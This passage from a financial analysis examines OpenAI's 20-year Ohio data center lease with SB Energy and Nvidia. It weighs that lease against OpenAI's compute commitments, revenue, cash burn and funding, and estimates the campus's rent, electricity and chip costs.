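It is less clear whether the $600 billion covers 12 GW or 16 GW. That would be $50 billion per gigawatt for 12 GW, or $37.5 billion for 16 GW. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of sales from each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 GW at Ohio, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, which fits 16 GW better. But the last Ohio buildings are due after 2030, so OpenAI would have to buy some of their equipment early for the $600 billion to cover all 16 GW.

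In either case, the $600 billion is an estimate of Nvidia's sales, and it includes plans as well as contracts. Some of the buyers will be cloud companies that pass the cost on to OpenAI, so adding the $600 billion to the Oracle and Microsoft contracts would count many of the same chips twice.

### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025, eleven months before the Ohio deal, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a different way to pay for computing capacity. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the capacity came online. OpenAI could then have used Nvidia's money to pay for computing, including Nvidia's own chips.

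The plan was only a letter of intent. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told an investor conference in December 2025 that the companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement". She added that Nvidia's sales outlook did not depend on the plan. At the time, OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and wanted to buy them directly.

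The companies never completed the investment in its original form. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, and Huang said the following month that the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

The Ohio deal achieves part of what the plan was meant to do. OpenAI will run Nvidia equipment in a building it rents itself, which gives it the direct relationship it wanted. Nvidia's maximum exposure of $105 billion is also close to the $100 billion it once planned to invest. But the investment would have given OpenAI cash that it never had to repay, while the guarantee gives it no cash.

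### OpenAI's changing totals

Within a year, OpenAI's total for future computing costs appeared to fall by more than half and then rise again. Much of the fall and rise may come from changes in what the figure covers.

| When | Amount | Period | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | "Commitments", linked to about 30 GW |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Compute |
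| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |
| November 2026 (Bernstein) | $614 billion | Through 2030 | Disclosed agreements, if all run on schedule |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly gave the $1.4 trillion figure in November 2025. He had earlier linked it to about 30 GW of capacity, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a gigawatt of AI computing generally costs $50 billion or more to build. The similarity suggests that Altman was counting the full cost of the capacity, including the parts that partners would finance at first.

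In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030, and presented this as a more moderate target. But the new figure covered roughly five years, while the earlier $1.4 trillion covered eight. If annual spending under the earlier plan rose in equal steps, so that the eighth year's spending was eight times the first's, the first five years would account for 15/36 of the total, or about $583 billion. The actual yearly schedule is unknown, but OpenAI could have announced the lower total without cutting its plans much.

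By July, OpenAI's forecast for its compute spending had reportedly risen 25 percent, from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026). Parekh also gives $750 billion as the new forecast but puts the earlier one at $665 billion, so OpenAI may have raised its forecast twice.

The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal that same month. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates that the figure is about 43 percent above the February target, but cautions that it includes "infrastructure" and may cover more than the target did. The $750 billion forecast supports that caution. If both July figures were current, infrastructure accounted for the $106 billion difference, and the forecast for compute alone had grown 25 percent since February.

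These are spending plans, which OpenAI can cut without breaking a contract. Bernstein's estimate is closer to what OpenAI has agreed to spend, although it too assumes that nobody delays or cancels anything. On that assumption, OpenAI would spend $614 billion through 2030 and a peak of $184 billion in 2031. The difference between Bernstein's $614 billion and OpenAI's $750 billion is probably, at least in part, spending that OpenAI expects but has not yet contracted for, which would be the easiest to cut.

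Bernstein's estimate for the first six years also totals $798 billion, more than the full value of the five cloud contracts. It must therefore include other agreements, perhaps leases or chip purchases, but the published summary does not list them.

### Why the amounts cannot simply be added

Several companies can announce deals for the same data center. Suppose Oracle rents a building for $12 billion over five years, fills it with $40 billion of Nvidia chips, and sells the computing power to OpenAI for $60 billion. The landlord, Nvidia and Oracle would report a combined $112 billion of business, but OpenAI would owe only $60 billion, because Oracle's price already covers the rent and the chips.

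AIStockWire puts leases in a separate table because tenants often resell leased capacity as a cloud service. The leases it lists total $201 billion across all companies, less than half of SB Energy's data center backlog. It evidently either omits the Ohio lease or values it far lower than SB Energy does.

The gigawatt figures overlap in the same way. Nvidia's 12 GW, AMD's 6 GW and Broadcom's 10 GW come to 28 GW, or 32 GW with the Ohio option. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Parekh. The chip agreements alone would account for roughly all of that. Most of the capacity at Oracle's campuses and in Ohio would house those chips, so adding the sites to the chips would count most of that capacity twice.

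Stargate is a $500 billion US building program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. AIStockWire counts the Oracle contract as part of it, OpenAI describes the Milam County lease the same way, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* includes the Ohio project. The $500 billion therefore consists largely of deals already in the table.

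Rent and chip costs usually overlap, but the Ohio rent does not cover the chips, so OpenAI has to pay for them on top of the rent. If another company bought the chips and rented them to OpenAI, OpenAI would still have to cover their cost over time.

The announced amounts also differ from what OpenAI owes today because of timing. Cloud suppliers usually deliver capacity in batches, and Bernstein expects OpenAI's costs to build up as each batch enters service, so a construction delay also delays those costs. But some contracts can require payment earlier. Oracle reported that in most of the large AI contracts it added during the first half of 2026, the customer either paid in advance for the chips or supplied them. Oracle did not name those customers, and its main OpenAI contract is older. If OpenAI had to prepay in this way, it would need the cash well before it could earn anything from the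 chips.

OpenAI might also recover some costs by reselling capacity it does not need. As with the Ohio buildings, this would be hardest in an industry-wide slump.

### Where the Ohio lease ranks

On the estimate above, Ohio is OpenAI's largest single commitment by total value, at roughly $390 billion compared with $300 billion for Oracle. It is also by far the longest. Each Ohio lease lasts 20 years from its own starting date, so the last would end around 2052. Oracle's contract runs for five years, and Bernstein puts the usual term of the three big cloud contracts at five to eight years.

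The Ohio lease's annual cost is less unusual. Averaged over each contract's term, OpenAI's annual payments for Ohio would be about a third of its payments to Oracle, whose price generally covers the chips as well. Little of the Ohio rent is due before the end of 2030, so a forecast that stops there leaves out most of what OpenAI has promised SB Energy.

The years just after that look the most difficult. The Ohio campus should reach full size in 2032, while Bernstein expects OpenAI's spending on its known agreements to peak in 2031. If OpenAI's largest payments to Oracle begin in mid-2027, they would run until about mid-2032. The Ohio rent would grow fastest while OpenAI was still paying its biggest cloud bills.

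When its cloud contracts expire, OpenAI can renew them at whatever size it can afford, but once a building in Ohio is finished, OpenAI is committed to 20 years of payments for it. The campus can house only Nvidia's chips, so the 16 GW of AMD and Broadcom chips OpenAI has said it will deploy will need space elsewhere, either at the cloud companies' sites or under further leases.

The Ohio commitment is more flexible before the buildings are finished. The leases give OpenAI termination rights tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If OpenAI ran short of money in 2029, the later Ohio buildings could be among the easier commitments to drop, but only if SB Energy had missed its deadlines. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to cut spending with its other suppliers or negotiate a way out.

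## OpenAI's revenue, losses and access to cash

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so it is hard to judge whether it can afford these commitments. It announces some figures, such as the size of a funding round, and gives others to investors, who often pass them on to reporters. The rest, which are the hardest to check, come from anonymous people who know the company's internal numbers.

| Figure | Amount | How it became known |
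| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | OpenAI told investors |
| Adjusted operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | Documents seen by The Wall Street Journal |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | About $50 billion | OpenAI told investors |
| Annualized revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Anonymous sources |
| Revenue forecast, 2026 and 2027 | $35 billion and $105 billion | OpenAI told investors |
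| Cash burn forecast, 2026 and 2027 | $45 billion and $40 billion | Anonymous sources |
| Cash burn forecast, 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion | Presentation for a computing deal, July 2026 |
| Cash, end of September | More than $100 billion | Press report |
| Cash, early December | $130 billion | One anonymous source |
| Investment announced in February | $110 billion | OpenAI's own announcement |

### Revenue and losses in the third quarter

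OpenAI told investors on a call on 10 November that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That was almost 50 percent more than the second quarter's $6.7 billion.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarizes documents The Wall Street Journal saw on the same results. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which is the loss from running the business without items the company chooses to exclude, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150 percent to 109 percent, which confirms the revenue figure, since $10.9 billion is 109 percent of $10 billion.

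Adding the losses back to revenue gives OpenAI adjusted costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter, or about $2.50 per dollar of revenue, and $20.9 billion in the third, or $2.09 per dollar. Its loss still grew, because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

The press has also reported a larger loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), this figure includes stock-based pay, which presumably explains most of the $2.6 billion difference. Paying staff in shares is a cost to shareholders but uses no cash, so the smaller loss is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its rent.

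### Ten billion a quarter and fifty billion a year

Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it measures the current pace of revenue rather than a year's receipts. Four quarters of $10 billion add up to $40 billion, but OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.

Both figures can be right because sales grew quickly during the quarter. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said annualized revenue rose 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. To reach $50 billion by the end of September, it must have been about $29 billion at the end of June. If it rose steadily, it averaged about $40 billion, which is $10 billion for the quarter.

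OpenAI's method is looser than the usual one. It combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A few weeks of heavy use by customers who pay by usage could therefore raise the figure by more than they add to the year's revenue. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

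### The $70 billion figure

On 29 September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). That was the best public figure until 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion.

Reporters have given two explanations for the difference. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes it to accounting. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an Anthropic model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

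Dina relays The Information's explanation that one investor estimated the $70 billion after hearing Friar's 70 percent growth rate. The arithmetic fits, since press reports had put annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and $40 billion plus 70 percent is $68 billion. But the August figure was the wrong starting point for growth measured from June, and it included revenue that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models.

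It is also unclear whether OpenAI encouraged the higher figure. A source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier indication to the company.

The quarterly results support the $50 billion figure, at least on OpenAI's own accounting. If annualized revenue had grown 70 percent to reach $70 billion, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion. The lower figure is also more useful here because OpenAI cannot use a cloud provider's share of a sale to pay its rent.

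### No growth in October and November

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, cites Wall Street Journal sources who put that figure nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook for the fourth quarter. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead attributes the shortfall to quarterly performance.

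Either reading fits the forecast OpenAI gave prospective investors in early October, that annualized revenue would reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. If annualized revenue had risen steadily from $50 billion toward $70 billion, it would have been about $63 billion at the end of November. The actual figure was 21 percent lower. Steady growth would also bring fourth-quarter revenue to about $15 billion, while a flat $50 billion pace yields $12.5 billion, or 17 percent less. To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, annualized revenue would have to grow 40 percent in December.

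The fourth-quarter results will probably look better than this. If sales stayed at September's pace, revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter. Added to about $22.4 billion from the first three quarters, that would bring the year's total to about $35 billion. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2026 forecast without resuming growth.

Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. The Journal's sources blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, but the model came out in mid-November, so it can explain only part of the stall.

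Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting problem, because OpenAI's revenue grew only 18 percent in the second quarter and then almost 50 percent in the third. The flat months matter mainly because OpenAI's plans leave little room for a pause in growth. To take in $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need to increase its revenue by about 11 percent every month from the November pace, reaching an annualized $175 billion by the end of that year. Its revenue grew faster than that from June to September, at the equivalent of 19 percent a month.

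### Cash burn

Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances quoted in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025. A Chinese account of the same report, 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves about $41 billion for the rest of the year.

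OpenAI's losses over the three quarters will account for about $32 billion of that if the fourth-quarter adjusted loss is about the same as the third's. The other $9 billion or so is probably spending that reduces cash immediately but appears in operating results later, such as equipment purchases or advance payments to suppliers. OpenAI is also paying to develop consumer devices and a custom chip code-named Jalapeño.

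The longest published forecast is in the July presentation, where OpenAI expected negative free cash flow, essentially cash burn, of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, Stan reports. If that total still holds and OpenAI burns $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined, it will burn another $193 billion from 2028 through 2030, when the first Ohio rent falls due. That is about $64 billion a year.

Burn also understates OpenAI's commitments. Stan points out that partners finance much of the $856 billion of compute and infrastructure in the July presentation. When SB Energy borrows to build in Pike County, none of the spending counts as OpenAI's burn, but OpenAI pays for it later as rent.

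### Money raised and money promised

OpenAI's largest recent source of cash is the $110 billion investment it announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. All three also do business with OpenAI, so part of the money will return to them as sales and rent.

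Investors often pay large sums in instalments, or only when the company has met certain conditions, so OpenAI may not yet have all of the announced $110 billion. Without a balance sheet, outsiders cannot tell how much it has received, or how much it could still draw from its banks.

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 金融界, and a source told Forlini in early December that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI probably burned about as much in October and November as it raised, so new money from the current funding round does not explain the difference. Perhaps the September figure was well above $100 billion, or another instalment arrived. The December source may also have counted investments that OpenAI could not spend immediately.

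OpenAI's September target for its current funding round was $30 billion, with the company valued at $1.4 trillion or more, but it has since cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced their allocations before a deadline at the end of October. The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates are leading the round. They and others had put in about $11 billion by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

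OpenAI has had trouble raising the other $9 billion and has given investors more time. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, it planned to approach wealthy individuals, but one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest. The adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

The $9 billion would cover less than three months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. The difficulty of raising it is more worrying than the amount. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could fund all of 2027's burn by selling only about 3 percent of the company, but it has so far struggled to sell half that much.

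A stock market listing could raise far more. On 15 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion according to Landymore, or more than $100 billion according to Dina. A similar sum would cover at least two years of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2027 rate.

OpenAI may not get terms as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, and OpenAI's was about 24 times as large on the same basis. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Two investors said that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly. Anyone who buys into the current round would then have an early paper loss, which is a good reason to wait for the listing.

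OpenAI's remaining option is to borrow. It plans to use the debt markets, but loans are expensive for it because the major credit agencies haven't rated it.

### How long the cash would last

An estimate needs a starting cash balance and a burn rate, and both are uncertain. The low starting balance is $96 billion at the beginning of 2027, which assumes that OpenAI had exactly $100 billion at the end of September, added $11 billion from the current round, and burns $15 billion in the fourth quarter. The average burn for the last three quarters of 2026 is just under $14 billion, but spending accelerated in the second half. The high starting balance is $125 billion, which is the $130 billion reported in early December minus $5 billion for the rest of the month.

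| Burn from January 2027 | Starting with $96 billion | Starting with $125 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 billion a year | 29 months, to May 2029 | 37 months, to early 2030 |
| $40 billion in 2027, then $64 billion a year | 22 months, to November 2028 | 28 months, to April 2029 |
| $60 billion a year, the assumed late-2026 pace | 19 months, to July 2028 | 25 months, to January 2029 |

The middle row is closest to OpenAI's own forecasts. On those figures, its known cash would run out around the time the first Ohio buildings open, well before the campus is complete in 2032. OpenAI would need new money even sooner, since no company can safely run its balance down to zero.

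These estimates also assume that OpenAI will meet its revenue forecast. Revenue of $105 billion and burn of $40 billion imply spending of roughly $145 billion in 2027. If OpenAI spent that much but took in only $75 billion, it would burn $70 billion. If revenue stayed at its current pace of $50 billion a year throughout 2027, it would burn $95 billion, nearly all of the lower starting balance.

The last case is unlikely, because OpenAI would cut its spending long before the money ran out, and some of its computing costs would fall if customers used its products less. But its long contracts with suppliers limit how quickly it could cut spending. Its need for outside money therefore depends most on the revenue forecast.

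### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's record for 2026 is better on revenue than on spending.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2026 | About $30 billion early in the year; $36 billion in July | $35 billion |
| Cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion in February | $45 billion |
| Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | At least $70 billion in October | $50 billion at the end of November |
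| Cash burn from 2026 to 2030 | $305 billion in May | $278 billion in July |

OpenAI now expects about $5 billion more revenue in 2026 than it did early in the year, but it also expects to burn $20 billion more cash. It must therefore be spending about $25 billion more than it planned, or roughly $80 billion instead of $55 billion. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*, notes that the company had once projected a burn of about $45 billion for 2028.

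The overrun was probably more a decision than a miscalculation. OpenAI wanted more computing power than it had planned for, and investors had just given it the money to buy more. It could decide to spend less, but a lender should still be wary of the $40 billion forecast for 2027. An overrun of the same proportion would raise that to $72 billion and leave $24 billion of the lower starting balance at the end of the year.

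The improvement in the five-year forecast, from $305 billion to $278 billion, deserves little weight. OpenAI made both estimates before the rise in its 2026 cash burn became public, and most of the five years are still ahead. By July, OpenAI was also counting on revenue of $350 billion in 2030, ten times what it expects for 2026.

### Reasons to expect more growth

OpenAI's sales have already grown as fast as its plans require. Revenue of $35 billion in 2026 would be nearly three times the 2025 total, which was only slightly more than the company now expects in a single quarter. Tripling again in 2027 would require a similar growth rate, but it would mean adding $70 billion of sales in a year, compared with a little over $20 billion in 2026.

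Business revenue is the strongest part of the case that OpenAI can pay for the lease. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and now makes up about half the total. This implies that it rose from about $12.5 billion to $25 billion and accounted for about three-fifths of OpenAI's growth. Consumer revenue must have risen from roughly $17 billion to $25 billion over the same three months, so OpenAI was not relying on one group of customers for growth.

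Most of OpenAI's users do not yet pay. The company told the Financial Times that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million, or about one in twelve, are paying. Serving the rest costs money, and advertising is the obvious way to recover some of it. A spokesperson told Forlini that the advertising business is "scaling rapidly", and OpenAI is also selling cybersecurity products under the name Daybreak. Without revenue figures for either, it is impossible to tell whether they could contribute noticeably to a $105 billion target.

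OpenAI also appears to be spending less on each task its models perform. Its costs per dollar of revenue dropped by 17 percent between the second and third quarters, even as it cut prices. If its prices fell by an average of 20 percent, for example, the same amount of work cost it about a third less. Part of that drop may come from spreading research and salaries over more sales, which would not continue if sales stopped growing. The full-year figures look worse than the quarter's. OpenAI burned roughly 60 cents of cash for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and expects to burn about $1.30 in 2026.

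### Price cuts and competition

The price cuts that helped OpenAI in the third quarter are also a reason to doubt the recovery. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, credited the recovery to new models, a greater focus on AI agents and "aggressive price cuts". A price cut can win customers once, but it lowers revenue from existing customers. After a 20 percent cut, for example, OpenAI would have to sell 25 percent more to take in the same amount. Rivals can also match the cuts. The stall in October fits the view that part of the summer's growth was a one-time jump.

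Anthropic is the most serious competitor for business customers. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although Anthropic's accounting method makes the gap look larger. The difference in profitability is harder to attribute to accounting. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, Dina reports, while OpenAI's was minus 109 percent. Anthropic could afford to cut prices for some time, and it now has the money from its listing. But its growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which is about the same as OpenAI's.

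Google and Amazon have both released new models since the middle of November. According to Forlini, Google's Neon is gaining share on OpenRouter, where developers can buy access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its data probably exaggerate how fast the wider market is moving. Amazon's Ergo is an open model, which other companies can run on their own computers without paying Amazon for each use. Models like it limit what OpenAI can charge for simpler work. Ergo had been available for only a few days when OpenAI's weak November figures came out, so it cannot have caused them.

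How much this matters will depend on the quality of OpenAI's own models. One early tester of GPT-6.2 said it was worse for coding than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but praised its ability to operate a computer. One tester's opinion is weak evidence, but the Journal's sources inside or close to OpenAI also linked the model to the company's sales. If a single release can stop growth, OpenAI's revenue depends on keeping up with its rivals every few months, while its Ohio rent will be due for 20 years regardless.

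### What only audited accounts could show

OpenAI chooses what to tell investors and when. On the 10 November call, while it was still trying to fill its funding round, it told them that annualized revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of September. October was over by then, and growth had apparently stopped. A listed company can also choose its timing, but it must publish full results every quarter and is legally responsible for them.

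OpenAI has not released or leaked several facts that matter for the lease. Its reported cash may include money set aside for suppliers or pledged as security. Its debts and the due dates of its largest payments are unknown. It is also unclear how much of its revenue comes from its own investors and suppliers, beyond SB Energy's small purchases.

Perhaps the most important missing figure is the split between research spending and the cost of serving customers, which can't be worked out from the adjusted operating loss. If OpenAI loses money mainly because it spends so much on developing new models, it could pay the Ohio rent in a bad year by doing less research. If it loses money on serving customers, more sales would increase its losses.

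If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will have to publish audited accounts at least a few months before SB Energy is due to hand over the first building in Ohio.

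## The yearly bill and the revenue needed to pay it

By the end of 2032, when the last buildings are due to open, the Ohio campus could cost OpenAI about $104 billion a year: $19 billion in rent, $5 billion for electricity and $80 billion for chips. None of these figures is public. The rent estimate is the best supported because separate calculations give similar amounts. The chip estimate could be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

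### Market rents

Landlords usually quote data center rents in dollars per kilowatt of capacity per month. In the second half of 2025, the average asking rent in the main US markets was $196.25 for tenants needing 250 to 500 kilowatts, according to CBRE, a real estate services company. CBRE reports that these rents rose 4.3 percent in the first half of 2026, which would bring the average to about $205. At that price, 8 million kilowatts would cost $19.7 billion a year.

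Each Ohio building, however, is about a thousand times the size of those in the average. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* notes that larger requirements "will price separately", and a tenant leasing a whole campus for 20 years can normally negotiate a discount. Land in Pike County should also be cheaper than in Chicago, where CBRE found asking rents of $200 to $230 in early 2026. At an illustrative $150 per kilowatt, OpenAI would pay $14.4 billion a year.

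The discount may be small, because OpenAI had few alternatives. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and asking rents for tenants needing 10 MW or more rose 6.7 percent in six months.

Tenants generally pay for electricity on top of these rents. Some landlords are moving to triple-net leases, under which the tenant also pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance. SB Energy's data center in Austin, known as Cosmos, has a triple-net lease, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the project's bond sale.

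If the Ohio leases are also triple-net, OpenAI would probably cover SB Energy's payments to Pike County. Under the November term sheet, the county would receive about $190 million to $240 million a year from the finished campus, which would add only about 1 percent to the rent.

### What SB Energy expects to collect

SB Energy's backlog is better evidence than market rents because it comes from the actual leases. Ohio's share of the backlog is roughly $390 billion, which averages $19.5 billion a year over 20 years, or about $203 per kilowatt per month.

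OpenAI's lease in Milam County, Texas, may have a different rent or length, but it is too small to change Ohio's share much. Ohio's share would be $377 billion if OpenAI paid $278 per kilowatt in Texas for 20 years, and $400 billion if it paid $200 for 15 years.

The $278 is the monthly rent per kilowatt at Cosmos, SB Energy's only other data center. SoftBank's lease there is worth about $2.5 billion over 15 years for 50 MW. On this estimate, the Ohio rent is 27 percent lower per kilowatt, a plausible discount for a site 160 times as large.

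It is less clear what the backlog covers. SB Energy earns money from both leases and service agreements with its data center tenants, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows IPOs, so the $19.5 billion may include some payment for running the buildings. It may also include electricity, which OpenAI appears to pay for through the lease. If electricity made up $5 billion of it, the remaining rent would be about $150 per kilowatt, the same as the illustrative market rent. The calculations below add electricity separately, so they may overstate the total by about $5 billion.

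The payments are also unlikely to be the same every year, because long leases often include annual increases. If the payments rose 2.5 percent a year and still totaled $390 billion, they would start at about $15 billion a year and end at about $24 billion. The lower early payments would help OpenAI in the early 2030s, when it will also be paying its largest cloud bills.

OpenAI's warrants in SB Energy barely change the cash it owes. According to W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, SB Energy granted the warrants as part of the Milam County deal and treats them as a discount on OpenAI's payments. The warrants reduce the revenue SB Energy records over the lease, but OpenAI can turn them into cash only by selling the shares.

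### What the $500 billion covers

The most widely reported cost of the campus is $500 billion, but accounts differ on whether this is a minimum or a maximum. The figure goes back to a June report by The Information, which The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026) summarizes as "at least $500 billion" at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a New York Times report that the cost could be "as much as $500 billion".

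The figure may be just a rule of thumb. The June report described a 10 GW campus, and a common estimate for AI data centers is $50 billion or more per gigawatt.

Chips account for most of the cost. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 IT-GW. At that rate, equipping all 8 IT-GW would cost $282 billion to $376 billion. If the whole campus costs $500 billion, that leaves $124 billion to $218 billion for land, power and building shells.

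The word "power" suggests that the $500 billion includes the gas plants, but it could mean electrical equipment instead. The plants and grid work would cost about $37 billion. If they are included, $87 billion to $181 billion remains for the data centers.

SB Energy's spending plans imply about $160 billion for Ohio, at $20 billion per IT-GW. That falls within the range with or without the gas plants, so it suggests the total is about the right size but doesn't show whether the $500 billion includes them. The distinction matters to OpenAI mainly because it would pay for the gas plants through its electricity price rather than its rent.

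### Turning a construction cost into a rent

A landlord needs enough rent to recover its construction cost with interest. The level yearly payment that does this is:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the construction cost, r is the yearly interest rate as a decimal, and n is the number of years. At 7 percent over 20 years, the yearly payment is 9.44 percent of the construction cost, or $9.4 billion for every $100 billion. The formula assumes that SB Energy recovers its whole cost from the lease and that the buildings have no value afterward.

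Recent AI financing gives some idea of the interest rate. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that the AI cloud CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, but about 10 percent on unsecured bonds, both for terms of about five years. Bonds for an AI data center campus in Indiana yielded 6.25 percent, according to CBRE. A 20-year investment in rural Ohio could carry a higher interest rate than the Meta-backed loan or the Indiana bonds, even with Nvidia's guarantee, because the money is at risk for longer.

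| Return the landlord needs | $124 billion cost | $160 billion cost | $218 billion cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 percent | $10.8 billion a year | $13.9 billion a year | $19.0 billion a year |
| 7 percent | $11.7 billion a year | $15.1 billion a year | $20.6 billion a year |
| 10 percent | $14.6 billion a year | $18.8 billion a year | $25.6 billion a year |

The middle column is the most useful because it relies on SB Energy's spending plan rather than a press estimate. If SB Energy spends $160 billion and collects $19.5 billion a year, it earns about 10.5 percent a year before running costs. That return is plausible for a developer that must pay both shareholders and lenders, so the backlog is consistent with the construction cost. The rest of this section uses the backlog figure, rounded to $2.4 billion a year per IT-GW.

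### Electricity

Suppose the campus draws an average of 8 GW, which allows for computers running somewhat below full load and for the extra electricity used in cooling. It would use about 70 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would add $700 million to the yearly bill.

OpenAI's electricity price is unpublished, but the cost of the gas plants gives a rough figure. Data Center Frontier puts the plants at $33 billion. Recovering that over 20 years at 7 percent would take $3.1 billion a year, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. An efficient gas plant needs about 6.5 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour, so if gas costs $4 per million BTU, fuel adds 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is 7 cents, or $4.9 billion a year.

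This estimate leaves out maintenance, staff and most grid charges, but it also spreads the whole cost of the plants over only their first 20 years. At 10 cents, the bill would be $7 billion.

OpenAI might have to pay for much of this electricity even if it did not use it. CBRE reports that US data center leases increasingly contain "take or pay" clauses, which make tenants pay for 60 to 85 percent of the power they reserve, regardless of use. A similar clause in the Ohio lease would cost OpenAI roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year even if it used no electricity.

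### Chips and their replacement

One generation of chips for the whole campus would cost about $329 billion, the midpoint of the range above. Nvidia says the site can support "multiple upgrade cycles" over 20 years but does not say how often OpenAI would replace the equipment.

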